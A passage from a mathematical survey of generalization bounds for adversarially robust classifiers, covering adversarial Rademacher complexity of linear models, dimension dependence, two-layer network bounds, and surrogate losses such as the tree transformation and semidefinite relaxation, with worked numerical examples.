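$\ell_p$ ball, which contains infinitely many points, and neither uses the weight norms.

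Changing the learner removes the dependence on $k$. Montasser and colleagues gave a method that can learn any class of finite VC dimension against any perturbation sets, though the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives a method that avoids this exponential dependence. In its simplest form, the method minimizes the robust training error on every subset of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Up to a constant factor, it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does in the worst case, whatever the perturbation sets. The guarantee applies to the combined classifier, which may lie outside the original class, and doesn't bound the robust generalization gap of a single trained network. Montasser and colleagues also showed that for some classes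 of VC dimension at most 1, no method that returns a member of the class can guarantee a low robust error, even with unlimited data and when some member has no robust errors. A guarantee for a single adversarially trained network therefore has to depend on more than the VC dimension.

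## Linear classifiers: an exact answer and a dependence on dimension

For a linear score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the worst input has a simple formula, so we can compute the adversarial Rademacher complexity to within a small constant factor. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives upper and lower bounds for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019), which was concurrent work, proves a similar upper bound. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the upper and lower bounds to attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm.

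### The worst-case score

Take labels $y=\pm1$ and an attacker who adds a vector $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ to the input. The signed score becomes $y\langle w,x\rangle+y\langle w,\delta\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality the second term is at least $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and some allowed $\delta$ reaches this value. So

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

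The norm $\|\cdot\|_{p^*}$ is called the dual norm of the attack. It is the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ attacks, and the largest absolute weight for $\ell_1$ attacks. With $w=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these three attacks lower the score by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

The reduction depends on the weights but not on the example, so an attacker lowers the margin of every input by the same amount, whether or not the input is in the training set.

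### An ordinary term and a term for the attack

Suppose the class $\mathcal F$ contains all linear scores with $\|w\|_r\le M$, and let $\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}}$ be the class of their worst-case scores. For random signs $\sigma_i$, write $u=\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $v=\sum_i\sigma_i$. Then

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}})=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|_r\le M}\big(\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

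The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so the two terms can be bounded separately. The first gives the ordinary complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$, because the products $\sigma_iy_i$ are again fair coin tosses. For the second, the best choice is $w=0$ when $v$ is positive. When $v$ is negative, the best choice is the $w$ with the largest dual norm. Call that norm $MD$, where $D$ is the largest value of $\|w\|_{p^*}$ among vectors with $\|w\|_r\le1$. Since $v$ is negative half the time, apart from ties at zero, the second term contributes $\varepsilon MD\,\mathbb E|v|/(2n)$. The mean of $|v|$ is at most $\sqrt n$, so

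$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues uses symmetry. Flipping every $\sigma_i$ changes the signs of both $u$ and $v$ but leaves the expectation alone. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ changes the sign of $\langle w,u\rangle$ only. The following three expectations are therefore equal:

$$\mathbb E\sup_w\big(\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}\big),\quad\mathbb E\sup_w\big(-\langle w,u\rangle+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}\big),\quad\mathbb E\sup_w\big(\langle w,u\rangle+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

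The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average. Averaging the first and third expressions cancels the attack and leaves the ordinary complexity as a lower bound. Averaging the second and third cancels the data and leaves only the attack. Khintchine's inequality gives $\mathbb E|v|\ge\sqrt{n/2}$, and the result is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}})\ge\max\Big(\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\ \frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big).$$

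The upper bound is never more than $1+\sqrt2\approx2.4$ times the lower one. In particular, the attack never reduces the complexity of the worst-case scores.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Yin and colleagues proved the same result, but with an attack term twice as large in the upper bound and an unspecified constant in the lower bound. Their proof of the lower bound uses an equality that in general holds only as an inequality. The equality fails when the attack term is larger than the data term in some coordinate, because the best weight there is zero but their formula still includes a positive contribution. The theorem is still correct, since the symmetry argument proves it without that step.

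Khim and Loh place separate limits on two norms of the weights, $\|w\|_2\le M$ and $\|w\|_{p^*}\le M_*$, and obtain

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}})\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, because the extra term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as the ordinary one does. Yin and colleagues emphasize instead that the extra term grows with the dimension. The two conclusions are compatible, because the dependence on $d$ in Khim and Loh's bound is hidden in $M_*$. If only $\|w\|_2\le M$ is known and the attack is in $\ell_\infty$, then $M_*$ can be as large as $\sqrt d\,M$.

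### The dimension factor

To find $D$, compare two weight vectors with $\|w\|_r=1$. A vector with a single nonzero entry has dual norm 1. A vector with all entries equal to $d^{-1/r}$ has dual norm $d^{1/p^*-1/r}=d^{1-1/r-1/p}$. Awasthi and colleagues show that no other vector beats the better of these two, so

$$D=\max\big(1,\ d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big).$$

| Limit on the weights | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
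|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

The factor is 1 whenever $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this holds only for $r=1$. The attacker can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ through each coordinate, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in total, and bounding the $\ell_1$ norm bounds this sum directly. Bounding the $\ell_2$ norm by $M$ still allows many small weights, whose absolute values can sum to as much as $\sqrt d\,M$.

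For CIFAR-10, take $d=3072$, $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.0314$ and $n=50{,}000$, so that $\sqrt d\approx55.4$ and $\sqrt n\approx223.6$. With $\ell_2$-limited weights, the upper bound on the attack term is

$$\frac{0.0314\times55.4}{2\times223.6}\,M\approx0.0039\,M,$$

and the lower bound is about $0.0027\,M$. With $\ell_1$-limited weights, the upper bound is about $0.00007\,M$, which is 55 times smaller. In a bound for the robust ramp loss these numbers are multiplied by $2/\gamma$. For $M/\gamma=10$, the attack adds at most 0.078 to the bound on the robust error rate in the $\ell_2$ case and 0.0014 in the $\ell_1$ case.

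The comparison holds $M$ fixed, which favours the $\ell_1$ limit. A vector with 3,072 equal weights and $\ell_2$ norm 1 has $\ell_1$ norm 55.4. Raising the $\ell_1$ limit to include this vector brings the attack term back up to 0.0039. So an $\ell_1$ limit helps when a classifier with a few large weights can fit the data, but not when fitting the data requires weights spread evenly over all pixels.

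The ordinary term also depends on the dimension, through the length of the inputs. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, images have a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx27.7$. The ordinary complexity of the $\ell_2$-limited class is then between about $0.088\,M$ and $0.124\,M$, so the attack raises it by less than 5%. More generally, the attack term $\varepsilon M\sqrt d/(2\sqrt n)$ exceeds the ordinary bound $MB/\sqrt n$ only if $\varepsilon > 2B/\sqrt d$. For dense images and small attacks, the explicit $\sqrt d$ therefore adds little to the total. It matters more for inputs with many coordinates and small length, such as vectors that are mostly zeros.

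For $\ell_1$-limited weights, the standard bound on the ordinary term is $M\max_{i,j}|x_{ij}|\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$, where $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of input $i$. It is about $0.019\,M$ for CIFAR-10 and grows only logarithmically with $d$. Awasthi and colleagues also tighten the ordinary term for $1<r<2$. The usual bound takes the $\ell_{r^*}$ norm of each input, with $1/r+1/r^*=1$, and then combines the $n$ norms by root-sum-of-squares. Their bound first combines the $n$ values of each coordinate by root-sum-of-squares and then takes the $\ell_{r^*}$ norm of the results, which is never larger. For example, if the inputs are the 10,000 coordinate unit vectors of a 10,000-dimensional space and $r=4/3$, the usual calculation gives 100 and theirs gives 10.

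Much of an attack's effect is on the training error instead. With $\ell_2$-limited weights at the CIFAR-10 setting, the attacker can lower every margin by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,M\approx1.74\,M$, and more data does not reduce this amount. Khim and Loh quantify the effect for the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\langle w,x\rangle)$. They bound the robust error rate by the average hinge loss on unmodified training data, plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ times the fraction of training examples whose worst-case signed score is below 1, plus the complexity and confidence terms. The middle term vanishes if every training example has a worst-case signed score of at least 1. They also note that minimizing the robust hinge loss is a convex problem, so adversarial training can find the optimum for linear classifiers.

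With $K$ classes and one weight vector $w_k$ per class, the robust margin under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is

$$\min_{k\ne y}\big(\langle w_y-w_k,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1\big).$$

Yin and colleagues use this formula to derive a margin bound whose attack term is of order $\varepsilon MK^{3/2}d^{1-1/r}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $M$ limits the $\ell_r$ norm of each $w_k$. The factor $K^{3/2}$ is about 32 for ten classes. Khim and Loh's bound grows only linearly in $K$, but it lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each class score, which overstates the robust loss. Neither paper gives a matching lower bound for more than two classes.

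### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test the predictions that an $\ell_1$ penalty reduces the robust generalization gap and that a higher input dimension increases it. They trained ten-class linear classifiers to minimize cross-entropy at the exact worst-case inputs plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each run used only 1,000 randomly chosen training images, to make the gap easier to see, and they repeated every setting of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ ten times. The gap fell as $\lambda$ rose.

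For the second prediction, they set $\lambda=0$ and compared three versions of the data. The original images have $28\times28=784$ pixels. They made a 196-pixel version by merging each $2\times2$ patch with values $a,b,c,d$ into one pixel of value $\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2}$, and a 3,136-pixel version by splitting each pixel of value $a$ into a $2\times2$ patch of pixels with value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image, so the ordinary bound for $\ell_2$-limited weights stays the same. The gap increased with the dimension.

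This experiment also makes the attack stronger relative to the image, because the expanded images have pixels half as bright but the attacker may still change each one by $\varepsilon$. To reproduce an original weight $w_j$'s contribution to the score, the four new weights must sum to $2w_j$, so their absolute values sum to at least $2|w_j|$. The attacker then gains at least $2\varepsilon|w_j|$, up from $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Training on the expanded images with radius $\varepsilon$ therefore has the same optimum as training on the originals with radius $2\varepsilon$. The result supports the formula $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, but it does not separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack.

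In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues used the whole MNIST training set to train a four-layer ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it against PGD with the same kind of $\ell_1$ penalty, and the gap under PGD again fell as $\lambda$ increased. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the $\ell_1$ norm is the right one to penalize. The plots show the gap but not the robust test error, and a penalty strong enough to push all weights to zero would also remove the gap while leaving a useless classifier. The experiments also include no $\ell_2$ penalty for comparison.

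### A lower bound for neural networks

The $\sqrt d$ carries over to neural networks because they can represent linear functions. Yin and colleagues consider all ReLU networks with one output and $\prod_i\|W_i\|_2\le s$, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They prove that the class of worst-case scores satisfies

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F^{\mathrm{rob}})\ge c\,s\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}n+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

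where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $c>0$ is a universal constant. The first term is at most $cs\,B/\sqrt n$.

The proof uses the identity $\rho(t)-\rho(-t)=t$. Let the first layer have the two rows $w$ and $-w$, let the last layer be $(1,-1)$, and let any layers between them be the $2\times2$ identity. The network then computes $\langle w,x\rangle$. Its first and last layers have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt2$, so the product is $2\|w\|_2$, and the class contains every linear function with $\|w\|_2\le s/2$. A larger class cannot have a smaller Rademacher complexity, so the linear lower bound applies with $M=s/2$. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the attack part of this bound is about $0.0014\,s$.

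Without an attacker, the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends on the dimension only logarithmically, apart from any dependence through the norms. The bound also assumes a limit on the sum of the row lengths of each matrix. Adding this limit would not remove the $\sqrt d$ under attack, because the first layer in the construction has only two nonzero rows. A limit on the $\ell_1$ norm of the first-layer rows would exclude the evenly spread vectors that cause the $\sqrt d$. Yin and colleagues prove a bound without explicit polynomial dependence on $d$ under such a limit, but only for two-layer networks and a surrogate loss.

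Because the proof uses only linear functions, it does not show how much depth or width worsens generalization under attack. A 2026 lower bound addresses networks of depth $L$.

### What a lower bound on complexity implies

For weights bounded in $\ell_2$ norm and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a lower bound on Rademacher complexity implies that every generalization bound that uses contraction to pass from the losses to the worst-case scores must contain a term of order $\varepsilon M\sqrt{d/n}$.

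The attack term in the complexity bound does not imply that any classifier in the class has a large robust generalization gap. If the loss is minus the signed score, the robust loss of a linear classifier is $-y\langle w,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. The second term is the same for every example, so it cancels when we subtract the training average from the expected value. Each linear classifier therefore has exactly the same gap with and without the attacker, for every $\varepsilon$ and $d$.

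The discrepancy arises because Rademacher complexity includes the effect of constant offsets that differ between functions. The class of constant functions with values between $-1$ and 1 has complexity $\mathbb E|v|/n$, or about $0.8/\sqrt n$, even though its generalization gap is zero because a constant has the same average on any sample. Yin and colleagues cite a result that Rademacher complexity matches the largest gap in a class up to constant factors. In general, that result needs a correction of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the largest absolute mean in the class. For worst-case linear scores, the correction is at least of the same order as the attack term, so the lower bound on the gap need not contain the attack term.

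With the ramp loss, the shift no longer cancels because it moves examples to a different part of the loss curve, so the gap can grow or shrink. If the attack is strong enough to make every margin negative, the robust loss is 1 on all data and the gap is zero. Contraction gives only an upper bound on the complexity of these losses, so a lower bound for the scores does not imply one for the losses.

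Even if some classifiers in the class have a large gap, the trained one may not, because training may avoid them. The Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues is stronger evidence that dimension can matter, because it applies to every learning method, though only for one kind of data.

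## Two-layer networks and substitute losses

With even one hidden layer, the worst input no longer has a simple formula, because the attacker's best direction depends on which hidden units are active, and the attack can switch units on and off. In early work, Awasthi and colleagues kept the robust loss and studied shallow networks, while Khim and Loh, as well as Yin and colleagues, replaced it with a surrogate loss that is never smaller and that standard proofs can handle.

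### A single ReLU unit

Take the functions $\rho(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $\|w\|_r\le M$, under an $\ell_p$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$. The ReLU never decreases, so the attacker's best move is the same as for a linear score:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}y\,\rho(\langle w,x'\rangle)=y\,\rho\big(\langle w,x\rangle-y\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

If the label is $+1$ and $\|x\|_p\le\varepsilon$, the worst-case score is zero for every $w$, because $\langle w,x\rangle\le\|w\|_{p^*}\|x\|_p$. Such examples add nothing to the complexity, so Awasthi and colleagues get the linear upper bound with the ordinary term computed only from the other examples. The attack term is still $\varepsilon MD/(2\sqrt n)$, where $D=\max(1,d^{1-1/r-1/p})$ is the dimension factor from the linear case.

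Their lower bound on the complexity is

$$\frac{M}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sup_{\|s\|_r=1}\Big(\sum_i\rho\big(\langle s,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon y_i\|s\|_{p^*}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Awasthi and colleagues note that the factor $D$ remains if enough examples have large terms in this sum. Negative labels are enough to ensure this. If $\|s\|_{p^*}=D$, every negative example with $\langle s,x_i\rangle\ge0$ has a term of at least $(\varepsilon D)^2$, and either $s$ or $-s$ meets this condition for at least half of the negative examples. If half of all labels are negative, the lower bound is at least $\varepsilon MD/(4\sqrt{2n})$, which is half the attack term in the linear lower bound. So on balanced data the ReLU does not remove the dependence on dimension.

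### One hidden layer: covering all the weights

Now let $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^hu_j\,\rho(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$, with $\sum_j|u_j|\le\Lambda$ and $\|w_j\|_r\le M$ for every hidden unit. Let $B_p$ be the largest $\ell_p$ norm of a training input. Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity of the worst-case scores by

$$\frac{M\Lambda D(B_p+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(h+1)\ln(36n)}\Big).$$

(The $n$ inside the logarithm comes from the proof and is missing from the theorem in the main text.) The result holds for any activation that is 1-Lipschitz and maps zero to zero.

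The proof lays a finite grid over the weights and compares each network $f$ with the nearest grid network $g$. Their worst inputs may be far apart, but the comparison can avoid this problem. Let $x_g$ be the worst input for $g$, and take the label to be $+1$. An attacker of $f$ could also choose $x_g$, so the lowest score of $f$ is at most $f(x_g)$, and

$$\min_{x'}f(x')-\min_{x'}g(x')\le f(x_g)-g(x_g).$$

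Both networks on the right receive the same input, so the difference is small when their weights are close. Exchanging $f$ and $g$ gives the other direction. Xiao and colleagues later built their bound for deep networks on the same kind of comparison.

Rounding the weights to a grid with spacing $\Lambda/(2\sqrt n)$ for the output weights and $M/(2\sqrt n)$ for each $w_j$ changes a worst-case score by at most $M\Lambda D(B_p+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, which gives the 1 in the large bracket. The square root comes from Massart's lemma, which bounds the complexity of $N$ functions with values of size at most $A$ by $A\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Here $\ln N$ is about $\ln(6\sqrt n)$ times the number of weights. The network has $h(d+1)$ weights, close to the $d(h+1)$ in the bound, so the bound multiplies a parameter count by norms.

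The bound is very large for image data. With Euclidean norms throughout, 100 hidden units and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it is about $9.5\,M\Lambda(B+\varepsilon)$. If $M\Lambda(B+\varepsilon)/\gamma=1$, the complexity term in a bound on the robust error rate is about 19, and reducing it to 1 would require about 26 million images. Much of this size comes from the proof, because the covering bound for a single hidden unit is about 300 times $M\Lambda(B+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, while the direct calculation for one ReLU unit has no such factor.

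Xiao and colleagues obtain a two-layer bound without the $\ln n$ and describe it as strictly tighter. They limit the Frobenius norms of the two layers, $\|W_1\|_F\le M_1$ and $\|W_2\|_F\le M_2$. For ReLU networks with Euclidean norms, this allows the same functions as before if $M_1M_2=M\Lambda$, because the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can be rescaled against each other. But the newer bound has a factor of $24\sqrt{\ln6}\approx32$ where the older one has $\sqrt{\ln(36n)}$, which is 3.8 for 50,000 examples. The newer bound is therefore about eight times larger at this sample size, and it becomes smaller only when $n$ exceeds $10^{400}$.

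### A bound without an explicit width factor

Awasthi and colleagues also tried to remove the factor $\sqrt{d(h+1)}$ with a second bound. It covers ReLU networks and attacks with $1<p<\infty$, which excludes the common $\ell_\infty$ attack. It also assumes that every training input has $\|x_i\|_p\ge\varepsilon$, which images easily satisfy. Under this assumption, the attacker can always maximize the loss by using the full radius $\varepsilon$.

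At the worst input for a training example, each hidden unit receives a positive, negative or zero value. The proof groups training examples that produce the same pattern and assumes that the attacker moves all inputs in a group by the same vector. Within a group the network is then linear, with a fixed shift. Let $\Pi$ be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and let $C$ be the number of different groupings that arise as the weights vary over the class. Up to constants and the choice of norm for the inputs, the bound is

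$$\frac{M\Lambda D(B+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\;C\sqrt{\Pi}.$$

The bound is useful only if $C\sqrt\Pi$ is well below $\sqrt n$, so the attacked training data must produce very few patterns of active and inactive hidden units, whatever the weights.

Awasthi and colleagues never bound $C$, and it can be large even for one hidden unit in two dimensions. Suppose the output weight is positive and $n$ inputs, all labeled $-1$, are spaced evenly around the unit circle. After the attack, the unit is active on the inputs in an arc slightly longer than half the circle. Rotating $w$ moves this arc and produces at least $n$ different groupings of the inputs. The factor $C\sqrt\Pi/\sqrt n$ is then at least $\sqrt{2n}$, so the bound grows with $n$, while the bound for a single ReLU unit shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

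Examples in the same group also need not share a common shift. Suppose $f(x)=\rho(x_1)+\rho(x_2)$, with label $+1$ and a Euclidean attack of radius 1. At $x=(0.5,3)$ the attacker's best move is about $(-0.5,-0.87)$. It brings the first unit exactly to zero, because pushing $x_1$ lower would not reduce $f$ further, and uses the rest of the radius on the second unit. At $x=(0.6,3)$ the best move is $(-0.6,-0.8)$. In both cases the attack leaves the first unit at zero and the second positive, but the shifts differ. The proof therefore works only if no hidden unit is exactly at zero at the worst input. Orthogonal weight vectors do not ensure this, contrary to what Awasthi and colleagues state, since the weight vectors in this example are orthogonal.

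They bound $\Pi$ in a special case where the hidden weight vectors are orthogonal, the output weights all equal 1 and the attack is Euclidean. If the attacked sample can produce every on-off combination for at most $t$ of the hidden units, then $\Pi\le\sum_{i=0}^t\binom hi$. For $h=100$ and $t=3$ this sum is 166,751, which exceeds the number of CIFAR-10 training images, so $t$ would have to be 2 or less to keep the sum below that number.

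Their bound on $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a constant that depends on the weights and inputs. If all norms are Euclidean, it reads

$$t\le\frac{4B^2\sum_{j=1}^t\|w_j\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2\min_j\|w_j\|_2^2}.$$

The sum is at least $t$ times the minimum, so the right side is at least $4tB^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is always larger than $t$ when $B\ge\varepsilon$, so the inequality gives no limit. Other norms can give one, for example when each input has only a few large coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues present the approach as a direction for further work, and it has not yet produced a width-free bound for general two-layer networks.

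### The tree transformation

Khim and Loh make the attacker stronger in a way that simplifies the mathematics. In their tree transformation, the attacker may choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output. For one hidden layer, this means a separate perturbation for each hidden unit, and the transformed score has an explicit formula:

$$Tf(x,y)=\sum_ju_j\,\rho\big(\langle w_j,x\rangle-y\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)\,\varepsilon\|w_j\|_{p^*}\big).$$

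For example, let

$$f(x)=\rho(x_1+x_2)-\rho(x_1-x_2),$$

with $x=(2,1)$, label $+1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $0.5$. The hidden units output 3 and 1, so the score is 2. The attacker wants the first unit low and the second high. Each weight vector has $\ell_1$ norm 2, so an attack can move either unit by $0.5\times2=1$. The first unit falls to 2, the second rises to 2, and the transformed score is $2-2=0$.

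No single perturbation achieves this, because lowering the first unit by 1 requires the shift $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and raising the second by 1 requires $(0.5,-0.5)$, which move $x_1$ in opposite directions. Across the perturbation set, the first unit's input stays positive and the second's falls no lower than zero, so the score is always $2x_2$ and its minimum is 1. The classifier therefore has a robust margin of 1 on its signed score, but the surrogate places the example on the decision boundary.

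In deeper networks, the perturbation for a path depends only on its first hidden unit and the sign of the product of the later weights along that path. One can therefore compute $Tf$ without listing the paths, by tracking a lowest and a highest value for each unit, layer by layer. This calculation is called interval bound propagation in the literature on certified defences.

The error can grow exponentially with depth. Consider ten layers with the weight matrix

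$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

followed by an output that reads the first coordinate. Two such layers return the original input, as long as every unit stays positive. At $x=(2,1)$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and label $+1$, the true worst score is $1.99$. The interval for each coordinate widens by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 in total, so the transformed score is $2-0.32=1.68$.

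The benefit is that the training inputs are fixed again, so Khim and Loh can use the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues. Let $\|W_1\|_F\le M_1$, let $m_1$ limit the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_{p^*}$ of each row of $W_1$, and let $a_j$ limit the $\ell_1$ norm of each row of $W_j$ for $j\ge2$. They prove that the transformed scores have Rademacher complexity at most

$$\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le\frac{(M_1B+\varepsilon m_1)\big(\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}\prod_{j=2}^La_j.$$

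For the robust ramp loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class then satisfies

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{tree}}(f)+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R_n^{\mathrm{tree}}(f)$ is the average ramp loss of the transformed scores on the training data.

The complexity term is much smaller than in the covering bound. In the earlier setting, with 100 hidden units of weight norm at most $M$, $M_1=10M$. For a small Euclidean attack with $M\Lambda B/\gamma=1$, the complexity term is about 0.19, compared with about 19 in the covering bound. However, the training term now measures a substitute loss, which corresponds to a hypothetical attacker.

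For cross-entropy, Khim and Loh also relate the surrogate to the ordinary training loss. The transformed signed score lies below the ordinary one by at most

$$\varepsilon\max_j\|w_j\|_{p^*}\prod_{j=2}^L\|W_j\|_\infty,$$

where $\|W_j\|_\infty$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of a row. In the two-unit example this is $0.5\times2\times2=2$, exactly the drop from 2 to 0. Since cross-entropy is convex in the score, the extra training loss is at most this amount times the average slope of the loss at the transformed scores. The slope is small where the transformed network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin.

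### A semidefinite relaxation

Yin and colleagues use a surrogate loss that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Let $v$ be the output weights for the difference between two class scores, let $w_j$ be the input weights of hidden unit $j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if that unit is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient of the score difference with respect to the input is then $\sum_jv_js_jw_j$. An attacker can therefore change the difference by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of this gradient over all on-off patterns.

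There are $2^h$ patterns, too many to check one by one. Write $s_j=(1+z_j)/2$ with $z_j=\pm1$, and write the $\ell_1$ norm as a maximum over signs $t_k=\pm1$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{t,z}\ \frac12\sum_{j,k}v_jw_{jk}\,t_k(1+z_j).$$

The relaxation replaces the constant 1 and each sign with a unit vector, and replaces products with inner products. This turns the problem into a semidefinite programme, which is solvable in polynomial time. Every choice of signs corresponds to a choice of vectors, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original.

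In the two-unit example, the gradient has $\ell_1$ norm 2 when at least one unit is on. Searching all patterns therefore gives a possible drop of $2\varepsilon=1$, which is exact. In the relaxed problem, let $2\theta$ be the angle between the vectors for $z_1$ and $z_2$. With the other vectors chosen optimally, the value is $1+\cos\theta+\sin\theta$, which reaches its maximum of $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$ at $\theta=45^\circ$. The relaxation therefore allows a drop of 1.21 and gives a worst-case score of 0.79.

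(The matrix printed by Yin and colleagues attaches the constant to the wrong group of variables. For the single unit $\rho(x_1-x_2)$ it gives a maximum change of $\varepsilon$, although the attacker can achieve $2\varepsilon$. Correcting the matrix does not affect their generalization bound.)

The relaxation is not always tighter than the tree transformation. Its penalty depends only on the weights, so it lowers the score by the same amount at every input, even where all hidden units stay inactive.

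| Worst-case score of the two-unit network, $\varepsilon=0.5$, label $+1$ | $x=(2,1)$ | $x=(-3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 0 |
| True minimum | 1 | 0 |
| Tree transformation | 0 | 0 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.79 | −1.21 |

For $K$ classes, Yin and colleagues bound the penalty for every pair of classes by a single number $\kappa(W)$, which they obtain by solving $2K$ semidefinite programmes. The surrogate is the ramp loss of the ordinary margin minus $\kappa(W)$. Suppose $\|W_i\|_2\le s_i$ for both layers, the absolute entries of $W_1$ sum to at most $b_1$, and $\|W_2\|_{2,1}\le b_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust error rate on new data is then at most the fraction of training examples with ordinary margin at most $\gamma+\kappa(W)$, plus

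$$\frac2\gamma\left(\frac4{n^{3/2}}+\frac{60\ln n\,\ln(2d_{\max})}{\sqrt n}\,B\,s_1s_2\Big(\big(\tfrac{b_1}{s_1}\big)^{2/3}+\big(\tfrac{b_2}{s_2}\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\right)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest of $d$, $h$ and $K$. (The paper prints $1/\gamma$ in front, but its proof gives $2/\gamma$.) The second term in the bracket comes from the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues for ordinary margins. The third accounts for the attack. Because $\kappa(W)$ is the same for every example, it adds at most its largest value divided by $\sqrt n$ to the Rademacher complexity.

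The dimension appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but $b_1$ can grow with it. If each of the first layer's $h$ rows has Euclidean length 1 and entries of equal magnitude, then $b_1=h\sqrt d$. The constants are also large. On CIFAR-10 with up to 3,072 hidden units, the bracket is about 72 even if $B$ and all four weight limits equal 1.

### Limiting the robust error but not the gap

Write $R^{\mathrm{sur}}(f)$ for the expected surrogate loss and $R_n^{\mathrm{sur}}(f)$ for its training average. Both surrogates are at least as large as the robust loss, so a bound on the surrogate's own generalization gap gives

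$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R^{\mathrm{sur}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{sur}}(f)+\text{(complexity)}.$$

This limits the robust loss on new data. Subtracting the robust training loss from both sides gives

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\big(R_n^{\mathrm{sur}}(f)-R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\big)+\text{(complexity)}.$$

The difference in brackets is the average amount by which the surrogate overstates the robust loss on the training data, and it does not shrink with more data. Suppose a network has robust loss 0 on all training examples and 1 on almost all new ones, while the surrogate loss is 1 everywhere. The surrogate then has no generalization gap, but the robust gap is close to 1. Surrogate bounds therefore bound the robust generalization gap only up to the average overstatement. Xiao and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that surrogate bounds cannot bound the robust gap. Subtracting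 the average PGD loss on the training set from the average surrogate loss gives an upper bound on the overstatement, because PGD never overstates the robust loss.

The gap matters for explaining experiments such as Schmidt and colleagues' on CIFAR-10. A surrogate bound cannot explain why the network failed on attacked test images if the surrogate loss was already high on the training set.

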